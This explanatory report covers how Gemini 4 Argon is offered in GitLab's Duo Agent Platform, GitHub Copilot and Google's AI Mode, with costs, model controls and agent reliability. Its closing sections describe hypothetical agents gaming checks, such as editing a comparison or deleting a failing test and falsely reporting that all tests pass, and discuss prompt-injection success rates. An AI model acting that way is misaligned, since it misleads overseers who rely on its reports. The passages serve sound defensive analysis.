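The selected model can also change during heavy use. When Google introduced the app's current limits in May, Li reported that subscribers who used up their allowance on the largest models would move to smaller, faster ones. If the quality of Gemini's answers suddenly drops, the cause may be the usage limit rather than the model the user selected.

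## GitLab Duo Agent Platform and GitHub Copilot

Software teams use GitLab to store their code, discuss changes and run automated tests. Customers can use it at GitLab.com, install it on their own servers (GitLab Self-Managed) or pay GitLab to run a separate copy for them (GitLab Dedicated). Its larger competitor is GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. Both companies sell agents that work on a customer's code and let customers choose Argon as the model those agents use.

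GitHub charges Google's per-token price for Argon, whereas GitLab charges a fixed amount for each call to the model. At December's rates, the 200-call job that costs $21.60 at Google's prices costs about $150 on GitLab.

### What the agent platform does

GitLab made its Duo Agent Platform generally available in January 2026. The agents work on the records a team already keeps in GitLab.

| Record | What it is | What an agent can do with it |
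|---|---|---|
| Issue | A description of a fault or a piece of work | Sort it, plan it or write the code for it |
| Merge request | A proposed change to the code, with its discussion | Write, review or revise the change |
| Pipeline | The automatic jobs that build and test the code | Find out why a job failed and correct the cause |
| Security finding | A possible weakness that a scanner has found | Judge whether it is real and propose a fix |

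Users give instructions in GitLab Duo Agentic Chat. The chat can access a project's issues, merge requests, commits (saved changes) and pipelines, according to GitLab's *Get started with the GitLab Duo Agent Platform*.

GitLab has flows for recurring work. A flow is a series of steps that one or more agents carry out, for example, to turn an issue into a merge request. A person, a schedule or an event can start a flow. GitLab 19.0, released in May, added triggers that start a flow when a merge request is ready.

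According to GitLab's release note, the platform came with built-in agents for planning, security and data analysis, and a catalogue where teams can share their own agents. Customers can also build agents that connect to software outside GitLab. In *Turn Jira tickets into GitLab merge requests with Duo Agent Platform*, Gan Baruch explains how to build one that takes its tasks from Jira, another company's work-tracking program.

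GitLab's case for running agents on its platform is that they have more context there. In *GitLab on Google Cloud*, Raquedan and Agadi (2026) argue that information about the merge request, the pipeline and where the code will run keeps a multi-step agent from stalling. This is plausible, because an agent on a programmer's laptop can read the code but may have no record that a colleague rejected the same change last month.

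The evidence for the claim is thin, however. GitLab reports on its blog that, in its own tests, agents needed up to 45 times fewer retries when they used Orbit, the company's searchable map of a customer's projects. That figure is the best case, so the typical reduction could be far smaller.

### From an issue to a merge request

Suppose the online shop has a discount code that should work until midnight on 30 November in Chicago, but customers find that it stops at 6 p.m. The GitLab features in this hypothetical example are real.

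1. A developer writes an issue that gives the code's expiry date, the wrong result and the right one, and assigns it to GitLab Duo Developer, the built-in agent for writing code.
2. The agent reads the issue and searches the project for the expiry check. The program compares the date with Coordinated Universal Time, which is six hours ahead of Chicago in winter.
3. The agent changes the check to use the shop's own time zone and adds a test with an order at 11 p.m. It then opens a merge request linked to the issue.
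4. GitLab runs the pipeline. An old test fails because it expects the code to expire at 6 p.m. The agent reads the log, corrects the old test and runs the pipeline again.
5. GitLab's Code Review Flow, a separate agent, comments that gift vouchers have the same fault. The developer asks Duo Developer to correct that as well.
6. GitLab recommends a colleague to review the change. The colleague reads it and merges it into the shop's code.

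The colleague should look hardest at the fourth step, where the agent changed an existing test.

At launch, GitLab's flows took a task from an issue to a merge request. In May, GitLab extended its Developer Flow agent (apparently an earlier name for Duo Developer) to cover the full life of the merge request, according to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.0 Embeds Agentic AI in Secrets, Merge Requests* (2026).

GitLab (2026) added an agent in version 19.2, released in July, that repairs merge requests for updating dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. The agent reruns the pipeline until it passes. The reviewer recommendations arrived in October with version 19.5.

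### Where customers can choose Argon

Argon is available to customers on GitLab's two paid plans, Premium and Ultimate, however they run GitLab, but they can't use it everywhere on the platform. GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models* lists the default model for each feature and the alternatives.

| Feature | Default model | Can customers choose Argon? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Chat | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |
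| Duo Developer and most other agents | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |
| Code Review Flow | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Security Review Flow | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Business Logic Security Scan | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Vulnerability Context Flow | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Recommend Reviewers Flow | Claude Haiku 5.5 | No |

The entry for Duo Developer is partly inferred. GitLab gives it its own default but doesn't list alternatives, so it presumably has the same choices as "all other agents".

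GitLab uses Argon only if someone selects it. If a team selects Argon to write code, a Claude or GPT model will still review that code. This may help, because a model from another company is somewhat less likely to miss the mistakes Argon tends to make.

It is unclear when GitLab added Argon. On 10 June, Raquedan and Agadi wrote that GitLab belonged to Google's early-access programme and that "new Gemini models keep landing in Duo as they ship". GitLab's promotional price for Argon ended on 30 November, which suggests it added the model in October or November. Its model list now also includes Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, the rest of the Gemini 4 family.

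GitLab does not appear to have published any results for Argon on long tasks. In June, four months before Argon's release, Raquedan and Agadi recommended the latest Gemini models for work ranging from code completion to changes across many files. GitLab generally advises starting with a cheap model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini, testing it thoroughly and moving up only if it can't do the job.

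GitLab marks many of the newest Claude and GPT models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, as subject to limited data retention by the model's provider. Argon has no such mark, which may matter to companies with strict rules on data.

### How a request reaches the model

A GitLab customer doesn't need a Google API key or a Google account. GitLab's *AI features based on 3rd-party integrations* explains that every request from a Duo feature goes through the AI Gateway, a service between GitLab's customers and the model providers. A request to Argon takes the following path.

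1. A user sends a message in the chat, or an event starts a flow. GitLab sends the instructions, the relevant code and the tool descriptions to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks that the customer has access to the feature and the chosen model.
3. The gateway forwards the request to Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where Argon runs.
4. Argon's answer comes back the same way. If Argon has asked for a tool, the agent runs it and sends a new request with the result. GitLab counts this as another call.

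GitLab's default Claude model takes the same route, because GitLab runs it on Google's platform as well.

GitLab makes model changes in the gateway, so they normally take effect whatever version of GitLab a customer has installed. A company that updates its servers only twice a year can still get a new model within days.

Under this arrangement, code also leaves the company's servers, even when the company runs GitLab itself. Customers who can't accept this can run their own gateway with a model such as Gemma 4, which Google lets anyone download. In August, GitLab introduced a gateway for Dedicated customers that runs in each customer's own environment and region.

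### Who chooses the model

On GitLab.com, the owner of a top-level group chooses the models for every project in the group. On Self-Managed and Dedicated, administrators choose them for the whole installation, according to GitLab's *Model selection*.

If an owner selects a specific model for the chat, everyone uses that model. If the owner keeps GitLab's default, users can choose any GitLab-managed model, including Argon, unless the owner limits them to a shortlist.

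The shortlist also applies to outside agents that use GitLab's credentials to reach a model. If an agent requests a model that isn't on the list, the gateway returns a 403 error. Some agents use more than one model. Claude Code, for example, uses a smaller one for background tasks, so it may fail in ways that are hard to explain if the owner allows only the main model. Changes to the list can take up to an hour to reach agents that are already signed in.

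An owner who has chosen Argon should check from time to time that it is still selected. When GitLab removes a model, every group that had selected it is switched to the feature's default, currently Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google removed Argon from Antigravity after seven weeks and plans to route requests to it automatically, so GitLab may remove it too.

### What a call to Argon costs

GitLab charges for agents in GitLab Credits, which have a list price of $1 each. Customers who commit to a monthly amount for a year or more can get a discount. *GitLab Credits and usage billing* lists the number of model calls that one credit buys. The last column below assumes that the discount-code job takes 30 calls.

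| Model | Calls per credit | Price per call | Price of 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | 6.7 | $0.15 | $4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (default) | 3.2 | $0.31 | $9.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, until 30 November | 2.86 | $0.35 | $10.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | $0.74 | $22.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December | About 1.33 | $0.75 | $22.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompts up to 272,000 tokens | 0.54 | $1.85 | $55.56 |

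In November, a call to Argon cost 12% more than one to the default model. It now costs 2.4 times as much, about the same as a call to Claude Opus 5.5. A team that chose Argon in the autumn because it cost little more than the default has good reason to reconsider.

GitLab also offers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at much lower prices. Goodtech's *GitLab 19.4* (2026) describes the models GitLab added in September as four times cheaper. GLM 5.3 costs 20 cents a call, close to a quarter of Argon's current price.

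What GitLab charges for Argon does not depend on the number of tokens in a call. The next table compares the two ways of charging at December's rates, using the examples from earlier sections.

| Work done by Argon | At Google's token prices | In GitLab Credits |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery-fee repair, in five calls | $0.10 | $3.76 |
| The 200-call job | $21.60 | $150 |
| One response of 65,536 tokens, not counting input | $1.31 | $0.75 |

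GitLab's method is most expensive when an agent works in many small steps, as agents usually do. The delivery-fee repair costs almost 40 times as much as its tokens, even without a caching discount. GitLab's price also has to cover the rest of the agent platform, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

GitLab is cheaper when a single call is very large. At Google's prices, 188,000 tokens of new input cost as much as one call on GitLab, before any output. It is unclear, though, whether GitLab lets Argon use its full context window or write its longest responses.

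Customers can save money by giving the agent fewer, larger steps. If an instruction names the five relevant files, the agent can request them all at once instead of searching one by one. This would save little on the Gemini API, because most of the repeated input comes from the cache.

Raquedan and Agadi say credits make spending predictable for a finance team, but this is true only of a single call. The agent determines how many calls a job takes, so the price of the job is hardly easier to predict than with tokens.

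### Who pays, and for what

GitLab includes credits with every paid plan. At the launch in January, these were worth $12 a month per Premium user and $24 per Ultimate user, according to Staples in *Announcing general availability for GitLab Duo Agent Platform*. The amount may have changed since then, because GitLab sets it in separate promotional terms.

If the monthly credit allowance is the same, a Premium user can make about 16 calls to Argon a month, down from 34 in November, and an Ultimate user can make about 32. One question in the chat can take several calls, so a single serious task could use up the month's allowance. Users can't share these credits or save them for the next month.

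The included credits probably don't cover any of the discount-code job. When a person uses the chat, GitLab charges that person's credits. But most flows run under a service account, which doesn't belong to any person, and GitLab charges these flows to the customer's group even if a person started them. Service accounts have no included credits, so GitLab uses the monthly credits the company has bought in advance, then on-demand credits at $1 each.

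A company has to accept GitLab's billing terms before it can use on-demand credits, and it can't withdraw from them for the rest of its subscription. GitLab emails customers when they have used 50%, 80% and 100% of their credits. Administrators can also cap what each user spends, which works better than email warnings for agents that run overnight, when nobody is reading email.

GitLab does not charge for a flow on GitLab.com that fails before it completes, even if the flow has already made many calls to a GitLab-managed model. If the 200-call job fails at call 190, the customer loses time but is not charged the $143. This presumably covers only technical failures, so the customer would still pay for a flow that finishes but delivers a bad fix.

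Some features have a flat price, however many calls they need. A code review costs 25 cents. Having an agent fix a security finding costs $4, and checking whether the finding is a false alarm costs $1. When GitLab introduced the code review price, it said competing tools charged $15 to $25 per review, according to InfoQ (2026). GitLab wants teams to use the tool on small changes as well as important ones.

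GitLab made automatic fixing of security findings generally available in April (Help Net Security, *GitLab 18.11 brings agentic AI to security fixes, CI pipelines*, 2026) and extended it in version 19.6 in November (クラウド Watch, *GitLab、エージェント型の脆弱性修正を拡張した「GitLab 19.6」をリリース*, 2026). The automatic flow has a flat price of $4, which would buy only five calls to Argon in the chat, so the flow is the better choice for any fix that takes more than a few steps.

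Companies willing to run their own gateway may be able to use Argon more cheaply. In May, GitLab made the self-hosted version of its platform compatible with Gemini models. GitLab charges one credit for every eight calls to self-hosted models, and the customer pays the model's supplier directly. The 200-call job would cost $25 in credits and $21.60 in tokens, less than a third of the normal price. But GitLab announced Gemini compatibility before Argon existed, so a customer would have to check that Argon works. On Self-Managed, GitLab also charges for calls to self-hosted models when a flow fails.

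Customers on GitLab's free plan can buy monthly credits to use the agent platform. GitLab lists selectable models only under its Premium and Ultimate plans, so these customers may not be able to choose Argon.

### Controls on agents from outside GitLab

Many programmers prefer an agent they already know, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, and they can connect it to their GitLab projects through GitLab's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for giving agents access to tools. At a July event, GitLab (2026) and Google Cloud showed GitLab's agent platform working inside Antigravity.

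In September, GitLab 19.4 added new tools for these agents, each with a default rule. According to APIs.io's *GitLab: Read Runs Unasked, Write Waits for a Human* (2026), read-only tools, such as those that fetch a merge request or list commits, default to "Always allow". Tools that write or delete default to "Always ask", so a person has to approve the action.

If an outside agent did the discount-code job with these tools, it could read the issue, the code and the failed test without asking, but it would stop to ask before adding a commit, opening the merge request or merging it.

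GitLab applies the rules on its own server, both to its own agents and to outside ones. This is a sound design because if each programmer set the rules for their own agent, one careless setting on a laptop could let an agent merge unreviewed code.

Under this default, an agent working overnight will stop at its first commit. In May, GitLab reduced these interruptions in the chat by letting users approve a trusted tool once for a whole session, within limits that administrators set. When the agent will run unattended, it is fairly safe to let it commit to a separate branch (a working copy of the code), but not to let it merge.

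APIs.io points out that the agent can't do a dry run, which would show an action's effect without carrying it out, and that GitLab doesn't document which actions can be undone. APIs.io also calls merging the least reversible thing an agent can do to a codebase. That is somewhat overstated, since a programmer can undo a merge with another commit. The main danger comes after the merge. If the pipeline publishes the shop's new code at once, customers may order at the wrong price before anyone reacts.

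The tools also help an agent save context by letting it fetch a job's log in parts of up to 512 kilobytes. A part of that size is still about 130,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, or an eighth of Argon's window, so an agent does better to request much smaller parts.

GitLab made the MCP server generally available in version 19.5 on 15 October, according to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026). GitLab says on its blog that agents can now do their work with fewer calls and less text to read.

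An agent gets no extra rights through the server. Each tool checks the user's permissions when the agent calls it, according to GitLab's *GitLab MCP server*, so an agent can't open a project that its user can't access.

The agent reads issues without asking for approval, and an issue may contain a prompt injection. On a public project, anyone can write one. GitLab makes users responsible for guarding against this and advises them to use the tools only on material they trust. The approval rule still gives some protection, since a misled agent has to ask before it changes anything.

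GitLab 19.4 also introduced a `/goal` command for the terminal, similar to Antigravity's. An agent that calls Argon once a minute would cost $45 an hour, so a spending cap is as important here as the approval rules.

### Argon in GitHub Copilot

Copilot is GitHub's AI assistant for programmers. On 13 October, the day of Argon's general release, GitHub (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon in GitHub Copilot* that the model was available on the Copilot Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. The roll-out was gradual, so some customers had to wait. Copilot's cheaper individual plans are not on the list, and GitHub gives no new models to people who still have an old annual plan.

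Users could choose Argon in the code editors Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, Xcode and Eclipse, in JetBrains' editors, and in Copilot's command-line tool, app and coding agent. The coding agent, which works on a task in the background, is the closest equivalent to GitLab's Duo Developer.

The web-hosting company Netlify also added Argon to its AI Gateway and Agent Runners on 13 October, so customers could use the model without their own API key, according to Netlify's *Google Gemini 4 Argon now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners*.

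GitHub bills Argon at Google's list price. If it also passes on the discount for cached input, the 200-call job costs the same through Copilot as through the Gemini API, a seventh of GitLab's price. Google's price increase on 1 December presumably applied to Copilot's customers too.

Argon was on by default on Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans. Administrators who wanted to examine it first had to disable it or turn off the setting that enables every new model. GitLab is not much stricter, since a group that keeps the default chat settings also lets its users pick any listed model. In both products, a company that wants to approve each model before its staff use it has to change the settings in advance.

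GitHub tested Argon before the release and reported that it solved more tasks than earlier Gemini models on every coding benchmark, with the largest gains in the command-line tool. GitHub did not name the benchmarks or publish scores. It compared Argon only with older Gemini models, so customers can't use the result to choose between Argon and the Claude and GPT models that Copilot also offers. GitHub sells access to all of these models and has little reason to favour Google's, so its report is somewhat more credible than Google's own claims.

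GitHub also found that Argon checks its work thoroughly before it finishes and tests edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs often fail. For the discount code, these would include an order placed exactly at midnight or on the night the clocks change. This is valuable when an agent works alone, because nobody else is there to notice a missed case. The checks require extra calls, however, and with a cached history of 100,000 tokens, each additional check costs about 7 cents on Copilot and 75 cents on GitLab.

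## AI Mode in Google Search

In AI Mode, a user asks Google Search a question in ordinary sentences, and a Gemini model searches the web, reads what it finds and writes an answer with links. The user can ask a follow-up question without repeating the first one.

Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 with users who opted in, and launched it in the United States that May. In August 2025, Google expanded the English version to more than 180 additional countries and territories, according to ETCentric's *Google Adds Paid Features to AI Mode, Now in 180 Countries*.

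### How AI Mode answers a question

An ordinary results page gives the user a ranked list of links for one query. The user opens some of them, compares the pages and often searches again with different words.

In AI Mode, the model splits a user's question into several narrower searches and runs them at the same time, a method Google calls "query fan-out". It then reads the relevant parts of the results and combines them into one answer, with links to pages the user can check.

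AI Mode is mainly for questions whose answers are on the web. The Gemini app can also search the web, but people use it for many other jobs, such as writing, working with their own files and running errands in tasks mode. When Google first offered subscribers a stronger model in AI Mode, in July 2025, BGR thought the Gemini app might still be better for advanced reasoning, mathematics and coding.

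### Who could choose Argon

Google added Argon to AI Mode for Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide on 13 October, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's Nick Fox and Robby Stein promised big improvements on "nuanced, multi-step tasks". They also said Argon was better at understanding what users meant and following instructions over long conversations.

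Subscribers chose Argon from a menu of models. AI Mode has had this menu since July 2025, when *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) announced Gemini 2.5 Pro for paying users. In June 2026, Google's help page for Ultra subscribers listed Gemini 3 Pro as their model in AI Mode. Argon presumably replaced it as the strongest choice, but it is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro stayed in the menu.

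People without a subscription kept the default model. In October the default was probably one of Google's cheaper Flash models, since the current default, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, did not come out until November.

It is also unclear how many questions a subscriber could ask Argon each day, or whether it worked in every language AI Mode supports. The rules for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google added four weeks later, are a reasonable guide. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reports that Carbon had daily limits and that users had to be 18 or over, be in a supported country and have a personal Google account.

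| Added to AI Mode | Model | Who could choose it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Ultra subscribers |
| November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone |
| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon | Pro and Ultra subscribers |

When Carbon arrived, Google still recommended Argon for most coding and knowledge work. Google seems to have removed Argon from the menu by 5 December. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026) lists only three models: Hydrogen for routine questions, Neon for harder ones and Carbon for the hardest. Google does not appear to have announced the removal.

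Users now open the menu with the "+" button in the search bar, on a phone or a computer. IT之家's *谷歌搜索引擎接入Gemini 4 Neon，AI Mode可手动切换模型* (2026) notes that subscribers have to switch to Neon manually. A subscriber who never opens the menu therefore probably gets the same model as a free user.

### A day at the museum

Suppose two parents and their 12-year-old child will spend Monday 15 February in a city they don't know. One parent uses a wheelchair. They ask AI Mode which two museums they can visit that day for at most €55 in tickets. The museums and prices in this example are invented.

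The model searches for museums that open on Mondays and for their winter hours, ticket prices and wheelchair access. The art gallery is closed on Mondays, which leaves the science museum and the maritime museum. According to their websites, both have step-free access.

The science museum charges €14 for an adult and €7 for a child, so the family would pay €35. The maritime museum charges €9 for an adult and €5 for a child, with free entry for children under 12. The 12-year-old pays the child price, so the total for both museums is €58, which is over the limit. A model might wrongly count the 12-year-old as free and give a total of €53.

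A better model would detect the problem and search again. It might find that the science museum sells a family ticket for €28, which lowers the total to €51.

But the maritime museum's lift broke yesterday. The museum has put a notice on its website, and Google's index, the stored copy of the web that Search relies on, still has last week's version of the page. If given only that version, even the best model will recommend a museum where one member of the family can't get past the entrance hall.

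| Step | What a stronger model can improve | What depends on the search index |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Keeping every condition in mind, including the wheelchair | Nothing |
| Finding pages | Choosing better searches and noticing when to search again | Whether Google has a recent copy of the right page |
| Reading them | Applying rules such as "under 12" correctly | Whether the page is accurate |
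| Writing the answer | Adding up the prices and pointing out what is uncertain | Whether there is a good page to link to |

A model like Argon should outperform the default model most on questions with several conditions. The answer to "When does the science museum open?" is on one page, and the default model can copy it just as well as Argon can.

The family can reduce the remaining risk by asking how recent the access information is, or simply by phoning the museum.

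### Bookings, calls and generated tools

AI Mode can also carry out tasks for users. In May 2025, Thurrott's *AI Mode in Search, New Gemini Features* described Google's addition of Project Mariner, an experimental agent that handled event tickets, restaurant reservations and local appointments in browsers on remote machines. That August, people in the United States still needed an Ultra subscription to use the agentic functions, and there was a waiting list.

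The booking help that Google announced in May 2026 leaves the reservation to the user. PhoneArena's *It's a giant leap forward for Google Search with new AI features* gives the example of someone who wants a private karaoke room for six that serves food on a Friday night. AI Mode lists the places that fit and links to their booking pages. This is slower than having an agent book the room, but the user sees the date and the cancellation terms before agreeing.

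Google can also contact local businesses to ask about prices and available appointments. Its help page lists hairdressers, car maintenance, phone repairs and pet grooming as examples. In June 2026, the feature worked in English for signed-in users in the United States. It saves the most time when prices aren't on the web, because searching can't find them.

Information agents monitor the web for news on a subject the user chooses, such as a rumour about a new phone. Google promised to release them to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the summer of 2026. PPC Land, a site about online advertising, reports that Google has extended its search agents for Ultra subscribers to every language AI Mode supports.

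Google also announced that Search would write small programs tailored to a user's question, including interactive graphs and simulations. A user planning a wedding, for example, could return to the same dashboard over several months. Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States were to get these custom dashboards and trackers first.

Argon probably didn't run most of these functions. Google said in May that the generated tools used Antigravity and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and there is no sign that it moved them to Argon in October. Selecting Argon changed the model that wrote a subscriber's answers, but may not have changed the one that built dashboards.

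Argon is also a poor fit for phone calls. It produces only text, so another program would have to turn its replies into speech, and the person on the other end won't wait long for an answer. The case for using Argon to write the generated tools is stronger because it is good at programming, but most people expect Search to be fast. Google made speed a selling point when it added Neon. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, quotes Stein's promise of "fast help on your tougher, multi-step Qs".

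### Is any of this long-running work?

Most AI Mode answers take seconds or at most a few minutes. The model may run a dozen searches for the museum question, but it doesn't edit files, run tests or spend hours correcting its own mistakes.

Argon's long output is of no use in AI Mode either, because a million-token answer would be less useful to a reader than a list of links. By Google's rule of thumb, a 600-word answer is at most 1,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of even the default limit.

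Deep Search, which Google added to AI Mode in July 2025, comes closer to long-running work. According to PhoneArena, it runs hundreds of related searches in the background and then writes a detailed summary with sources. It suits research before a large decision, such as a career change. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time, and it is unclear whether Google ever switched it to Argon.

Such a search can find more text than fits even in Argon's context window. If Deep Search ran 300 searches and opened five pages of 2,000 tokens for each, it would collect 3 million tokens, about three times the window's capacity. It would have to select the most useful passages or summarise them as it went along. An early mistake in selection could affect the whole report, because the model would never process the pages it had left out.

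An information agent may keep working for months, but it can do this by repeating a short check and reporting anything new. If it misses a story in one check, it can still find it in a later one. An agent that rewrites a program, however, has to build each step on the previous ones, so its errors can accumulate.

### Accuracy and visits to publishers

No independent test seems to have measured the accuracy of Argon's answers in AI Mode. The benchmarks in Google's launch material cover programming and professional work, and Fox and Stein gave no figures for the improvements they promised in Search.

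Tests of the models outside Search are only a rough guide to how they perform in AI Mode. Franzen noted that Carbon was stronger than Argon overall but hallucinated more often. In AI Mode, both models can draw on web pages, which should prevent some of these errors. Even so, the result suggests that the top model in the menu may not always be the most accurate.

A link helps only if the linked page supports the answer. In the museum example, a link to the maritime museum's price list would look reassuring beside the wrong total, and the family would find the mistake only by opening the list and reading the rule about children. Google warns people who use its price-checking function that AI responses may include mistakes.

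The same links matter to the people who write the pages. On an ordinary results page, the family might have opened both museums' websites and a local blog about wheelchair access. With AI Mode, they may open only the page that sells the tickets. The museums still get their visitors, but the blog loses a reader and any advertising income, even if the model used it for the answer.

Many publishers complain that AI answers reduce visits to their sites, and Google disputes this. No public figures seem to separate Argon's effect from that of other models. Its effect was probably small, because only paying subscribers could choose Argon, and only for about seven weeks. The default model matters far more to publishers, since it writes the answers for everyone else.

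A stronger model could either reduce or increase traffic to websites. Users have less reason to open a page when the model answers a complicated question completely, but it may also find an obscure but excellent source and send it readers who would never have reached it through an ordinary search.

In the week of Argon's release, Google made links more prominent in AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of ordinary results pages. Search Engine Land reported on 15 October that the update added more links, more context and information about creators. More links give publishers more chances of a visit, but only comparing clicks before and after the update would show whether people use them.

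## Security and reliability when Argon works unattended

Mistakes matter more when nobody is watching an agent, because the agent keeps building on them. Suppose the online shop has an agent move its old orders to a new database overnight. At step 12 of 100, the agent confuses the day and the month, so an order from 3 April is now dated 4 March. A programmer at the screen might spot this within minutes and stop the job. If the programmer is asleep, the agent carries the wrong dates through the other 88 steps, and the shop may first learn of the mistake when a customer complains that it wrongly refused a refund for being too late.

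### How small errors add up

A long job can fail even when every step is very likely to succeed. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time, and a 200-step job about 13% of the time.

Google does not appear to have published a per-step success rate for Argon, so these figures are only an illustration, but 99% is realistic. *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Argon's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of terminal work, as 57.4%. If each task took 50 steps and Argon never recovered from a mistake, it would have got about 98.9% of its steps right.

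In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood the date format, for example, will get hundreds of orders wrong. Because errors are concentrated in fewer runs, flawless runs are probably more common than the formula implies, but the bad runs are worse.

Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains on its index partly to fewer hallucinations, which should help with long jobs. Tests usually catch a function name that an agent has invented, but there may be no test that would catch an invented refund deadline.

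### Checks and recovery

The odds improve greatly if the agent checks its work as it goes. The last column below assumes that checks catch 90% of mistakes immediately and that the agent fixes every mistake they catch, so only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake uncorrected.

| Steps in the job | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
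| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Even with these checks, a 500-step job fails about four times in ten. For the job to succeed 95% of the time, the checks would have to catch about 99% of mistakes.

The timing of a check also matters. An agent that checks only at the end of a 100-step job, and starts over each time the check fails, needs about 273 steps on average to get a correct result. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only the ten that failed, it needs about 111. Both figures assume the check never misses a mistake. In the database job, the agent could compare the number of orders in each month before and after the move, which would expose the wrong dates early.

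Some work is much easier to check than other work. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Argon agents replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A program can automatically compare the pictures from the old and new decoders, and Google says they were identical. Agents are also rewriting more than 800,000 lines for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. No single comparison can show whether that code is safe, and at the end of September Google was still auditing, testing and reviewing it before putting it into use.

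An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can undo it. It can restore a database from a backup, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Approval steps, such as those in Antigravity, the Gemini app and GitLab, are most valuable before actions that can't be undone, even though a single approval request can hold up an overnight job until morning.

### Shortcuts

A check is no help if the agent takes a shortcut, also called reward hacking, which means passing the check without doing the task as intended. In the database job, the agent could make the monthly totals match by editing the comparison instead of correcting the dates. The programmer would see a successful check in the morning and have no reason to look further.

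Google said at the launch that shortcut attempts had fallen to 2% on coding benchmarks, according to Newsroom America. The summary doesn't name the benchmarks or give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

If the 2% rate carried over to a company's own work, about one job in 50 would include an attempt to cheat. The real rate could be higher, because benchmark designers usually put a lot of effort into their tests, while a small company's tests may leave many more ways to cheat. It could be lower, because an ordinary job often has no test worth cheating on.

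At a rate of 2% per job, an agent left to do ten jobs has an 18% chance of attempting a shortcut in at least one of them. The 2% figure applies only to Argon. Gemini 4 Neon has replaced Argon in Antigravity, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it has also replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so users of those products can no longer rely on the 2% figure.

A developer should store the checks where the agent can't edit them, whichever model they use. In the database job, a separate program could compare the monthly totals after the agent finishes.

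### Cheating in teams of agents

Antigravity's `/swarm` command and GitLab's flows can assign several agents to one job, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will attempt a shortcut. If each of three agents independently attempted a shortcut in 2% of jobs, about 6% of the team's jobs would include an attempt.

However, agents that share their work may not be independent. Of the three agents that added euro prices to the shop, for example, the invoice agent might delete a failing test and announce on the message board that all tests pass. The other two may then trust the report or copy the method, which could turn one dishonest result into three in a single night.

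A verifier, such as the one in `/swarm`, can reject dishonest work, but if the rejection appears on the shared board, other agents can still see how the cheat worked. Keeping rejections off the board and showing each agent only the finished work it needs may make the team safer, although it also makes coordination harder.

A low rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about a team, and Google's 2% figure probably comes from agents working alone.

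### Hostile instructions

An honest agent can still do harm if a prompt injection in an email, web page or file misleads it. Google reported that these attacks succeeded against Argon 0.7% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to 凤凰网, this was the lowest rate of any model in Google's comparison. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%.

Argon's rate is very good for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one works would rise as follows.

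| Attempts | Argon, at 0.7% each | GPT-6 Astra, at 8.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 50% | More than 99.9% |

An agent that answers a shop's customer emails at night could easily receive 100 hostile messages from one sender. A person reading them would notice the attack after the first few.

The calculation overstates the risk from an attacker who sends the same message each time, since a message that failed once will probably fail again, and understates the risk from one who studies each failure and changes the next message. It also assumes that 0.7% is the attack success rate for a single attempt. If the benchmark already allowed several attempts per attack, Argon is more resistant than the table suggests.

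Unfamiliar tools could also raise the rate. A benchmark can cover only a limited set of tools, but Gemini app users can connect a new service by entering its server address, and developers can write their own tools for the API. A model that has learned to ignore commands in a web page may still follow the same commands in a status message from the shop's warehouse system.

The damage from an attack depends on what the agent can do, so restricting its permissions is a better defence than a low attack rate. If the email agent can look up orders but can't pay refunds, an attacker who takes control of it gets no money. The agent could still leak customers' addresses, which is a reason to let it look up only the order under discussion.

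### Monitors that can stop the agent

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post published on the day of Argon's general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain how Google tries to keep the model within its limits. Google trained Argon to respect the boundaries of the system it works in, report bad results honestly, and stop to ask a person for confirmation. Colantuoni (2026) summarises the post in *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico.

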